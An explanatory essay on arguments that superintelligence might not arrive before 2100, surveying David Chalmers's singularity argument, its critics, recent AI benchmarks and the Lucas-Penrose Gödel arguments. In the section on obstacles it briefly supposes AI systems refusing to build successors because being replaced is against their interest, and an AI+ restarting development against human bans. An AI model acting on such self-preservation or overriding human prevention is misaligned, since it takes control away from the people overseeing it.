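# Could superintelligence be delayed beyond the twenty-first century? The conceptual, computational and ethical arguments

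## What does it mean to say superintelligence could come after 2100?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far exceed the best human minds at nearly every kind of thinking. Some forecasters expect it within a few years, but a number of philosophers and computer scientists have given reasons to think that the twenty-first century could end without it. Some hold that machines cannot do what minds do, or that researchers still lack the necessary ideas. Others point to limits on learning, computing power or the returns to research. People might also be able to build superintelligence but decide not to.

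### Human-level AI, AI+ and superintelligence

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "Human-level AI" is a less confusing name for this, and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) means roughly the same thing. His "AI+" is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Superintelligence, or "AI++", is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

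The mouse comparison sets a very high bar, and most people who use the word "superintelligence" mean something lower. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, a definition he and Vincent Müller repeat in their expert survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has petitioned for a halt to superintelligence development, means AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, illustrated the idea in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026) with a cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion people.

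When superintelligence arrives depends on how it is defined. Machines could outdo every expert at every desk job by 2060, yet by 2100 there could still be nothing as far beyond Einstein as Einstein was beyond a mouse. A sceptic who had predicted a later date would then be right by Chalmers's definition, despite having been wrong about most of what people had hoped for or feared. An argument for delay is therefore much more useful if it also gives reason to think that machines won't outdo experts at desk jobs this century.

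All of this assumes that minds fall on a single scale. Chalmers calls this a simplification, and it causes problems even at the human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several targets that forecasters call AGI. One is a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person; another is a good result on psychologists' tests of reasoning, memory and perception; a third is a measurable effect on the whole economy. A system could meet one of these targets and miss another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that more evidence about what the system does would not settle whether it is AGI, because the dispute is over what should count as AGI.

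### Why a date for one is not a date for another

Chalmers lists four early forecasts that people often quote together. The statistician I. J. Good expected an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, predicted a "singularity", meaning a runaway growth of intelligence, by 2021, but later withdrew the estimate. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Kurzweil was predicting a much more modest event than Good was, so their dates can't be compared directly.

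*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes writers for still using AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably, and the CBS News article is an example of the resulting confusion. On when superintelligence could emerge, it cites the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that estimates one to ten years, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, who said that AI would need years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively. West's estimate is for human-level AI, so to get a date for superintelligence, one has to add the time it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence.

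Chalmers allows decades for the step from human-level AI to AI+ and decades more for the step to superintelligence, though he thinks years would also be reasonable. If human-level AI arrives in 2060 and each step takes 25 years, superintelligence arrives in 2110. Someone who correctly expected human-level AI this century would then have been wrong to expect superintelligence this century too. If each step takes a year, the two dates nearly coincide and the distinction hardly matters. A late date for human-level AI implies a late date for superintelligence, because a machine far above human level is also at human level. But to infer when superintelligence will arrive from an early date for human-level AI, we also need an estimate of the gap between them.

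### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the usual argument for expecting a short gap. A machine that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than people can, that machine could design one better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided, Good added, that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher David Thorstad counts Chalmers, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the argument's later defenders.

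Good's argument starts with a machine that is already better than people at designing machines, so it implies nothing about when that machine will exist. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes his separate prediction that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, but he was closer on method. He expected the first such machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the leading AI companies now build large artificial neural networks. His missed date is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of when the first such machine will arrive, but it doesn't weaken his argument about what would follow. That argument is weakest in its assumption that greater intelligence brings enough extra skill at designing intelligent machines, generation after generation, for the process to speed up rather than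 peter out.

### Impossible, not yet possible, or not built

Someone who says there will be no superintelligence this century could mean any of three things, and the arguments for the three have little in common.

Superintelligence would be *impossible* if human thought depended on something nonphysical that no engineer could reproduce, or if human minds were already as intelligent as any mind can be. Chalmers mentions both possibilities and finds neither very plausible. If either is true, superintelligence will never arrive, before or after 2100.

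Superintelligence may be possible but *not yet possible for us* by 2100, because people have not worked out how to build it or lack the resources. Or people may be able to build it, but it is still *not built* because they choose not to, governments stop them, or a war or another disaster intervenes. Chalmers calls causes of this second kind "defeaters", which he defines as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He admits in a footnote that the distinction is not sharp, since a lack of resources could be described either as a missing capacity or as an unfavourable circumstance for using it.

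Each claim depends on different evidence. A single working superintelligence would refute the claim that superintelligence is impossible, and the human brain already comes close to refuting the same claim about human-level AI, at least for anyone who thinks the brain is a physical machine. Claims about what people will be able to do by 2100 depend on rates of progress, and claims about what they will refuse to do depend on politics. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they would introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, which is some evidence that people might refuse but has no bearing on whether machines can think.

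These claims are also easy to confuse. A critic may set out to argue that no machine could ever understand language, for example, but show only that present machines do not. That would still be a reason to expect delay, but the critic would then need to explain why the delay should last past 2100. From December 2026 to the end of 2100 is 74 years. It has been 71 years since John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues conjectured, in a 1955 research proposal, that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. To keep superintelligence out of this century, an obstacle would therefore have to last longer than the field of AI has existed.

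The claim that superintelligence will come after 2100 isn't absurd. The ultraintelligent machine that I. J. Good expected by the end of the twentieth century is already a quarter of a century late, and Chalmers observed in 2010 that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. But a delay past 2100 is a stronger claim than many sceptics defend. Showing that the current method will stall supports a delay only until somebody finds another method. To defend the longer delay, one has to argue that nobody will find one in seven decades, with far more people and money devoted to the search than in the previous seven.

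Slow effects on society are also different from a late arrival of superintelligence. The computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast this transformation happens. Someone who agrees with them could still expect superintelligence in 2035, because offices, courts and hospitals might take a long time to make much use of it.

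### How barriers combine

A "barrier" here is any proposed reason why superintelligence would not arrive by a given date. Conceptual barriers are that machines may be unable to do what minds do, or that researchers may not know what to build. Computational barriers concern the resources needed. The problem may be intractable, meaning that it can be solved in principle but the time required grows too fast with the size of the problem. Chips and energy may also run short, or each improvement may take more research than the last. Ethical barriers concern the decision not to build superintelligence.

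A single barrier that lasts until 2100 is enough to delay superintelligence past that date. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three kinds of barrier has a one in ten chance of lasting that long, and that the chances are independent. The probability that all three fall is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of delay. If each has a one in five chance, the probability of delay rises to about 49%. Someone could therefore find each argument for delay unconvincing and still have to assign delay a substantial probability.

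The same arithmetic is easy to abuse. Splitting one worry into five "barriers" and giving each a 10% chance produces a total of 41%. The chances are also unlikely to be independent. If AI systems become good at research, they might supply both missing ideas and better chips. When barriers tend to hold or fail together, the total is lower than it would be if they were independent, and in the extreme case three barriers at 10% each still total only 10%. The ethical barrier may instead be more likely to hold when the others fail, because people have more reason to ban a technology that looks close. That pattern could raise the total for three barriers to as much as 30%.

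A barrier also has to block every route that would otherwise be open before 2100. Chalmers names at least four routes to human-level AI: writing the program directly, machine learning, artificial evolution, and brain emulation, which is a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Ignorance of how intelligence works would probably stop someone from writing the program by hand, but it would be much less of a problem for someone copying a brain neuron by neuron. Human-level AI reached by copying might then help people find the rest of the path to superintelligence.

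Several barriers in succession could delay superintelligence past 2100 even if none of them lasted the whole 74 years. For example, if the necessary ideas arrived in 2065, the hardware took another fifteen years and a moratorium then lasted twenty-five, superintelligence would come in 2105.

### AI in December 2026

The leading AI systems are extremely strong in some areas and weak in others. They have settled a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. It scored 99.9% when the setup preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, and 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes. AI systems do much worse at long, untidy office work. The Decoder's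 *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* (June 2026) reports that the best model at the time met every requirement on just 3% of tasks from multi-week projects, though newer models have appeared since. The programmer Jay Kruer writes in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* (2026) that models need laborious oversight even on simple tasks and generalise well only to tasks close to their training.

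An argument for delay has to account for models' strengths as well as their weaknesses, and the weaknesses change quickly. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% on the same games when they were released in March 2026. Six months later, scores were close to the maximum. A sceptic who points to models' weakness at office work today needs a reason to think it will last longer than their weakness at the games did. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* (2026) describes a possible reason, suggested by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which is that models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer automatically and reward the model for getting it right. This is possible for mathematics and code but mostly not for writing and consulting, and it is an open question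 how much of general intelligence can be checked this way.

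## What did David Chalmers argue, and is he a sceptic?

David Chalmers is not a sceptic about superintelligence. In his 2010 paper, he argued that it will arrive within centuries unless something specific stops it. He recalls arguing vigorously for the possibility of an intelligence explosion on Australian television in 1996. A sceptic who heard him speak in New York in 2009 complained that year on the blog Rationally Speaking that Chalmers read too much science fiction, and counted him among the "advocates of the possibility of a Singularity".

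Chalmers did not argue for a long delay, though a reader can come away from the paper thinking that he is a sceptic. He allowed centuries where enthusiasts allowed decades, went through the ways the process could fail, and thought human-level AI this century only somewhat more likely than not. These points are useful to someone who expects a long delay.

### An argument with three premises

Chalmers set out the case for superintelligence as a numbered argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step was wrong and what rejecting it would cost. In slightly simplified wording:

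1. Human-level AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If human-level AI exists, AI+ (AI more intelligent than any human) will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, superintelligence will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So superintelligence will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

He calls the three steps, in order, the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. The repeated condition excludes events and choices that would stop the work, such as a nuclear war or a ban.

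The time limits in Chalmers's argument are loose. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so "before too long" means within a few centuries, or perhaps one century more. Chalmers chose these limits because they made the premises easier to defend while leaving a conclusion still worth arguing about.

Chalmers's time limits, such as "within centuries", are the latest dates he was prepared to defend. They don't predict that superintelligence lies beyond our lifetimes, just as a promise to deliver a parcel within a month doesn't predict that it will take a month. He gave his own expectations separately.

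Because the limits are loose, his argument also can't rule out a delay past 2100. His conclusion would still be true if superintelligence arrived in 2250. Someone who expects it in the twenty-second century could therefore accept all his premises and disagree with him only about speed.

### Why expect human-level AI at all?

Chalmers's main support for the first premise is the emulation argument. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, and that people will be able to emulate it before long. An emulation would behave about as intelligently as a human, so it would be human-level AI. He also replies to philosophers who deny that a machine could match a brain or that a simulated brain would have a mind. The emulation argument doesn't require settling the question about minds, because he measures intelligence purely by what a system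 does.

His second support is an argument from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. But evolution may have been lucky. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in a commentary on the paper that we would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved even if that had happened only once in the universe, because there would be no one on the other planets to notice that it hadn't. Our existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. The intelligence of octopuses, which evolved separately from ours, is better evidence. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to the journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evolution of human-level intelligence on a planet like Earth is not exceedingly improbable. In his reply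 that year, Chalmers accepted that the worry had some force and treated the evolutionary argument as secondary to emulation.

Neither argument includes a date. Chalmers came closest to giving one when he answered the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, who suggested that the brain might be too complex for anyone to emulate soon. Chalmers thought it more than likely that by the end of this century people would be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and the way those connections change. He then allowed a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall layout, and a third for the body and its surroundings, which puts the finish around 2300.

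Chalmers deliberately allowed extra time to show that even a pessimist about neuroscience should accept "within centuries", though the figure quoted alone makes it sound as if he expected a very long delay. He called the numbers "seat-of-the-pants estimates", and they apply only to brain emulation. A report by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested that emulation might be possible within decades. Chalmers doubted this a little, but he never said that human-level AI had to wait for emulation. The leading systems of 2026 came from machine learning, and the emulation schedule would affect the date of superintelligence only if progress in machine learning stalled.

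### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. If human-level AI comes from an extendible method, someone will soon improve the method and get AI+. The case for the extension premise therefore depends almost entirely on whether the method will be extendible.

Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't be extended to create greater intelligence. Biological reproduction is one, because, as Chalmers notes, getting better at it would not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since copying an average brain more accurately would not make it more intelligent. It might help indirectly, because researchers could run the copies faster, link them together, or experiment on them in ways they couldn't on a living person. Machine learning looks much more promising,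 because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. It has also worked best so far, which makes the extension premise easier to believe now than it was in 2010. It would be an odd coincidence if people could create intelligence up to the human level and no further, though an opponent could still argue this.

Getting from AI+ to superintelligence takes many steps. The first AI+ system, AI₁, is δ times as intelligent as its creator, AI₀. If, following Good's reasoning, AI₁ can design an AI₂ that is better by the same ratio, and each later system can do the same, intelligence grows by a factor of δⁿ after n generations. Chalmers uses a hundredfold increase as an example of what might count as superintelligence, which would take log 100 ÷ log δ generations. That is 49 generations if each gains 10%, or 12 if each gains 50%.

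The time needed to reach superintelligence depends on the length of a generation. At one generation a year, 10% gains produce superintelligence in about half a century. At one every five years, they take almost 250 years, so the explosion would last well beyond 2100 even if every machine improved on the last by the full 10%. Chalmers therefore needs a further assumption to justify "soon after". He suggests that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains, so each step will take them less time than the first step took us. This is plausible for thinking, but less obviously so for work that requires building factories or waiting for experiments.

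A hundredfold increase also presupposes a scale for measuring intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure, somebody can nearly always find another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He restricts it to measures that fit our ordinary sense of what is more intelligent than what. He also offers a version that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It assumes some capacity G, such as programming ability, for which any increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with more G. It also assumes a capacity H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which can be brought to any given level by a large enough increase in G. If people can create a system with more G than they have, G grows explosively and H rises with it. This version improves the argument because someone who thinks that "intelligence" names no single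 thing can no longer dismiss it on that ground.

Both versions rely on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that more intelligence brings at least proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. He calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument and admits that it may fail, most obviously through diminishing returns. His evidence is that small differences among people seem to make large differences to what they design. He credits Alan Turing with the computer, for instance, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This support is fairly thin, because Turing had training and opportunities that most people lack, and one great invention is little evidence that the next would come as easily to a slightly cleverer inventor.

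A better test came from a schoolteacher in an audience at Berkeley, whose idea Chalmers reports in his 2012 reply. A superteacher would be someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching people to teach is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, and a "teaching explosion" would leave present-day education far behind. Nobody expects this to happen. Being 10% better at teaching doesn't make a person's pupils 10% better at teaching, and the human brain sets a limit in any case. The parody has the same form as Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, so the form alone can't make Good's argument convincing. His argument depends on whether designing AI is less like teaching and more like making machine tools that cut more accurate machine tools.

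Chalmers has a fallback argument in case the thesis fails. Even if machines could not become much cleverer than the best humans, they could become faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that does in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years. He says such a being would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, though perhaps not as far as we are above mice, a difference that hardly matters for most practical purposes.

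### What "somewhere over one-half" leaves

In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by about 2040. But his credence (degree of belief) that it would exist before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half".

Chalmers was cautious because he thought the main obstacle was software. Faster chips would not help much until somebody found the right algorithms, and in his view nobody had come close. He also believed that most neuroscientists found Ray Kurzweil's dates for brain emulation too optimistic. He took the record of failed predictions seriously, since many had not been obviously unreasonable when they were made.

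Suppose "somewhere over one-half" meant 55%. There would then be a 45% chance that human-level AI arrives after 2100 or never. Superintelligence by 2100 has to be less likely than human-level AI by 2100, because it also requires two further steps, which might not happen or might take too long. If the chance that those steps would then follow by 2100 is below about 91%, superintelligence this century is less likely than not.

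The length of the gap matters a great deal. The table spreads the 55% evenly from 2040 to 2100, on the assumption that nothing interrupts the later steps.

| Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Human-level AI must arrive by | Chance of superintelligence by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2098 | 53% |
| 10 years | 2090 | 46% |
| 20 years | 2080 | 37% |
| 50 years | 2050 | 9% |

The last row corresponds to two steps of 25 years each, well within what Chalmers meant by "soon after". So a person could have accepted his whole argument in 2010, shared his credence about human-level AI, and concluded that superintelligence would very probably not arrive this century. The same person could have taken "somewhere over one-half" to mean 75%, assumed a ten-year gap, and put superintelligence by 2100 at about 63%. His figures are too loose to settle whether he thought superintelligence more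 likely to arrive before or after 2100. But they do show that expecting it late was a respectable position in 2010, even for someone who thought the intelligence explosion likely in the long run.

### The obstacles and how seriously he took them

An intelligence explosion needs a capacity that amplifies itself, a link between that capacity and other capacities that matter, and somebody or something willing and able to use it. Chalmers groups the possible obstacles by which of these three requirements they would block.

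*Structural obstacles* would prevent the self-amplification. Human intelligence might already be close to the highest possible, or just below the level needed to design something more intelligent, or the gains might shrink with each generation. Chalmers considers shrinking gains the most serious of these obstacles. He doubts that human intelligence is near the limit, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. He also considers whether gradual improvement might get stuck at a point where every small change makes the system worse. He thinks designers could often escape by "hill-leaping", which means identifying a better but quite different design and moving straight to it.

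*Correlation obstacles* would confine the explosion to abilities that few people care about. Machines might become extremely good at programming without getting much better at settling wars or running a hospital. Today's uneven progress, with AI far ahead in mathematics and code and far behind on messy office work, is roughly what the early stages of such an obstacle would look like. Chalmers replies that programming ability only has to bring the ability to *create systems* that have the other abilities. A brilliant programmer who was bad at diplomacy might still write a program that was good at it. This reply is good but incomplete. If progress on office work is slow because nobody can automatically check whether the work is good, an AI designer would face the same difficulty as a human one, at least until it found a better way of judging.

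*Manifestation obstacles* are the defeaters, which keep people or machines from creating a superintelligence they are able to create. Some are situational. A world war could stop technological progress before anyone reached AI+, and Chalmers said he couldn't exclude it. Resources might run out, as they do in most feedback loops in nature, but he expected foreseeable supplies of energy to last for many generations of AI+. The others are motivational. Most people might stop wanting superintelligence as it drew near, or governments might block it by legal, financial or military means. AI+ systems might refuse to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they worked out that being replaced was not in their interest.

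Chalmers considered manifestation obstacles the most serious kind and motivational defeaters the most likely among them. He didn't argue for this ranking at length. He seems to have reached it because he found the other obstacles less convincing and because both humans and machines could have good reasons to stop, though he was not confident that they would. When he discussed the matter with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not prevent AI+, since holding back would make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. He also thought that prevention might not work indefinitely, because a single AI+ that badly wanted to create successors could restart the process, although any other existing AI+ systems might be able to restrain it.

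Chalmers was asking whether there would ever be superintelligence. Delaying it past 2100, though, doesn't require preventing it indefinitely. Seventy-four years would be enough, or a shorter ban if human-level AI came late. An obstacle too weak to rule out superintelligence may therefore still delay it beyond this century.

### Twenty-six commentaries

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited responses to the paper and published 26 of them across two issues. In his reply, Chalmers counts about four as wholeheartedly in favour of the view that a singularity is likely, including those by Kurzweil and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Another eleven or so leaned that way or discussed the idea sympathetically. Three were mildly sceptical and about seven wholeheartedly so. (The numbers add up to 25 because he leaves out Richard Brown's article, which is about consciousness.)

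That comfortable majority is weak evidence of support for the singularity, because many of the sympathetic contributors were writing about something else, such as whether a person could survive being copied onto a computer. Chalmers counted only about twelve articles that focused on whether there will be a singularity or human-level AI at all, and the seven wholehearted sceptics wrote more than half of them. An invited symposium isn't a survey, but it does show that in 2012 the people who most wanted to argue about the question mostly disagreed with Chalmers.

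He was not much impressed by their arguments. Of the seven, he thought only Selmer Bringsjord, Drew McDermott and Plotnitsky had engaged in detail with the reasons he gave for his premises. Among the others, the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield feared that AI would lack understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen embodiment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers answered that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, engineers can supply both, by giving the AI a robot body among other intelligent systems or by simulating its surroundings along with its brain. This would require more resources, and so might take longer, but he saw no reason to think it impossible.

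Chalmers's views on timing are clearest in his reply to the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who argued that existing AI was so limited that human-level AI must be far off. Chalmers agreed that the distance might cast doubt on human-level AI within years, and perhaps within decades, but said that it did little to cast doubt on human-level AI within centuries. He thus declined to defend the timescale that matters for the question about 2100, and would have had little or no disagreement on that point with a sceptic who said "not for ninety years".

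A few commentators thought defeaters more likely than Chalmers did, or a different kind more likely. Awret notes that McDermott and the writer Pamela McCorduck both expected the defeaters to be structural. The philosopher Jesse Prinz concluded that "we are doomed either way". He reasoned that if superintelligence is likely, then superintelligent beings have probably already created vast numbers of simulated people, and we are probably among them. Our creators would then be likely to destroy us before we became clever enough to threaten them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved, with the creators collecting the statistics at the end, so they would have little reason to fear us. Prinz also thought that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might wipe us out before superintelligence arrived. Chalmers stood by his claim, which was only that superintelligence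 would come if there were no defeaters.

The economist Robin Hanson made the opposite complaint, that the conclusion was too weak to matter. He said human intelligence is rising anyway, through the slow growth in IQ scores and through cultural development, and would eventually reach superintelligence too. Chalmers calculated that at three IQ points a decade, three centuries would add 90 points, which might make people into something like AI+ but would leave them far short of superintelligence.

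Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 concentrated on the proportionality thesis. He suspected that the prospects for a full-blown singularity might depend largely on it. He also said he had no knockdown argument that superintelligence was possible.

### How his view has changed

In March 2019 Chalmers debated the philosopher Daniel Dennett in Brooklyn before an audience of more than 1,200. The moderator's published transcript, *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), records Chalmers coming down "on the side of possible", while Dennett agreed that it was possible but doubted that anyone would or should build it. Chalmers said that human-level AI would not come in the next twenty years, but "maybe" would this century. He said that genuine superintelligence was also possible, but would not happen in twenty years or in fifty.

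Nine years of progress in AI had barely changed his earliest plausible date, which was 2040 in the paper (three decades from 2010) and 2039 in 2019 (two decades on). "Maybe" sounds a little less confident than "somewhere over one-half", though one word said on a stage is weak evidence. If we take "not in fifty years" literally, superintelligence had only the three decades from 2069 to 2100 in which to arrive this century. This is as close as Chalmers has come to predicting a long delay.

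Chalmers expected progress to be fast once it began. According to Brockman's transcript, he thought that an AI able to design AI as well as people can would be better at it than people within a year or two. He liked Dennett's idea that AI should remain a tool that gives advice and leaves the decision to a human, but he thought that companies, governments and armies would all have strong reasons to let machines act on their own advice, because people would be too slow. He pointed out that Tesla's cars used to show the driver a route and had since gained a button that let the car follow it by itself. This seems at odds with his view in 2010 that motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacle to superintelligence. The two views are compatible, since people could build autonomous machines and still refuse to build superintelligent ones, but the commercial and military pressures he described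 would work against both kinds of restraint.

Language models changed Chalmers's mind about the pace of progress. In WashU's *Q&A*, published before a talk on whether ChatGPT can think, he said they were the first systems for which comparison with human-level intelligence was becoming a serious question. He said they still made all kinds of mistakes, but that a machine passing for a human in conversation had gone from unthinkable to "maybe even happening".

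By June 2026, when Chris Hayes interviewed him for MS NOW's *The AI End Game* (2026), Chalmers had moved a good deal further. He recalled that as a student he would have said human-level AI might take a hundred years, according to a transcript posted online in *Are you a 'PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE'?* (ry, 2026). He was a graduate student in the early 1990s, so that would have meant the 2090s. He told Hayes that over the past fifteen years everything had gone much faster than he and many others expected, and that people were now seriously asking whether it could happen within five years. He didn't give a date of his own, but he answered "definitely yes" to the question of whether AI would eventually match or exceed the best humans at many things.

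That answer is a little narrower than it sounds. It covers many abilities but not all, it has no deadline, and an AI could exceed the best humans at many things while still falling far short of superintelligence as he defines it. But he also said that existing systems are at least as good as an average human at all kinds of things, including mathematics, coding, writing and philosophy. In 2010 he used the average human as his yardstick for human-level AI, and said he would be surprised to see it by 2040. Most, and perhaps all, of what he meant by human-level AI has now arrived, fourteen years before that date.

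He has also changed his view of what was holding AI back. In 2010 he thought the bottleneck was software. In 2026 he told Hayes that the neural network that set off the current boom in 2012 had an architecture much like older ones, and that the big difference was computing power: "We just had to wait until there was enough compute". If that is right, he was wrong in 2010 about the obstacle on which he had partly based his dates, and the paper's credences are a poor guide to what anyone should believe now. The mistake doesn't affect the premises, because they don't depend on those dates.

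Chalmers remains a pessimist in another sense. He told Hayes that the risks of AI were enormous, from human extinction to a loss of meaning in a world where machines did all the work, and that he found it hard to be optimistic on balance. This kind of worry usually presupposes that the technology will arrive, though people sometimes confuse it with doubt about whether it will. If enough people came to share the worry, it could become one of the motivational defeaters that he listed in 2010. Someone arguing for a delay past 2100 can use that list to identify where progress might stop, but they will need their own reasons for thinking that it will stop for 74 years, because Chalmers never offered any.

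## Is there something minds do that machines cannot?

Several philosophers and scientists have argued that no computer will ever match human thought. If any of them is right, superintelligence might never arrive, this century or later. But most of their arguments rule out only one way of building a mind, or concern a machine's inner life rather than its abilities.

### Lucas and Gödel's theorem

The most precise of these arguments comes from logic. A formal system is a fixed set of starting assumptions, or axioms, with mechanical rules for deriving statements from them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system that covers basic arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "This sentence cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved that sentence, it would contradict itself. So a consistent system, one free of contradictions, can't prove the sentence, and the sentence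 is therefore true.

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that minds are not machines. His argument runs as follows:

1. A machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so the arithmetical truths it can produce are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent, the machine cannot produce the system's Gödel sentence as a truth.
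3. A human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So for every machine there is a truth that a mind can see and the machine cannot produce.
5. So no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Giving the machine the missing sentence as an extra axiom doesn't help, because the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Having the machine keep adding such sentences to itself doesn't help either, because it must do so by some finite rule, and the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence too.

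The weak point is the claim that a human can see that the sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that it is true *if the system is consistent*, and a machine can prove that conditional statement too, as Chalmers (1995) pointed out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. A consistent machine can't prove its own consistency, but nobody has shown that people can prove theirs. Mathematicians have been badly wrong about consistency before. In 1902, Gottlob Frege was about to publish the second volume of his logical foundations for arithmetic when Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

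Lucas granted that people contradict themselves, but called these lapses "mistakes rather than set policies", which people drop once they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, he also suggested that we may have to assume our own consistency to think at all. Both points may be right, but neither shows that we know we are consistent, which his argument requires. We could have to assume our consistency without knowing it, and a person who corrects every mistake they notice may still have others they never find.

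The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected that we might be machines too complicated for us to understand. To construct a system's Gödel sentence, a person needs to know the system's rules in detail, and nobody knows the rules of their own brain. Lucas replied that other mathematicians, and even computers, could help. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can assert it consistently, but that does not show that everyone except Lucas has a non-mechanical mind.

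Even a sound version of the argument would give little support to someone who expects a long delay. Lucas said he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He accepted that machines might do better than people in nearly all respects, and he admitted that the question they cannot answer is trivial. A machine that surpassed every human at science, strategy and persuasion, but could not show that one peculiar sentence about itself is true, would still be superintelligent in the sense that most people care about.

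### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that if a formal system captured our reasoning, we could inspect its axioms and rules and see that it was sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Chalmers answered that a simulated brain would have no neat list of axioms to inspect. It would be a huge process that took in a statement and eventually output "yes" or "no", and nobody could tell by looking at it whether its answers were always right. The same is true of a large neural network.

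Penrose had another argument, which most commentators missed and which Chalmers found much harder to answer. Slightly simplified, and with a mathematician named Ada as the reasoner, it goes like this:

1. Suppose Ada knows that a formal system, F, captures all her reasoning.
2. She knows that she is sound, so she knows that F is sound. She also knows that F′ is sound, where F′ is F with the true statement "Ada is F" added.
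3. So she knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But Ada is now equivalent to F′, because she is F and knows it. So she can establish the sentence and also cannot.
6. So Ada cannot know that she is F, whichever formal system F may be.

On this argument, Ada could still be a formal system without knowing it. But the conclusion would be awkward for anyone who hopes neuroscience will one day discover which computation the brain performs.

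Chalmers came to think that the mistake is assuming that Ada knows she is sound. At Daryl McCullough's suggestion, he adapted a result by the logician Martin Löb to show that certainty about one's own consistency leads to a contradiction, even without any assumption about machines. Let G be the sentence "Ada does not believe G". Ada reasons that if she believed G, she would know that she believed it and also believe, as G states, that she didn't, which is a contradiction. She is certain that she never contradicts herself, so she concludes that she does not believe G. But this is what G states, so she now believes G and has contradicted herself.

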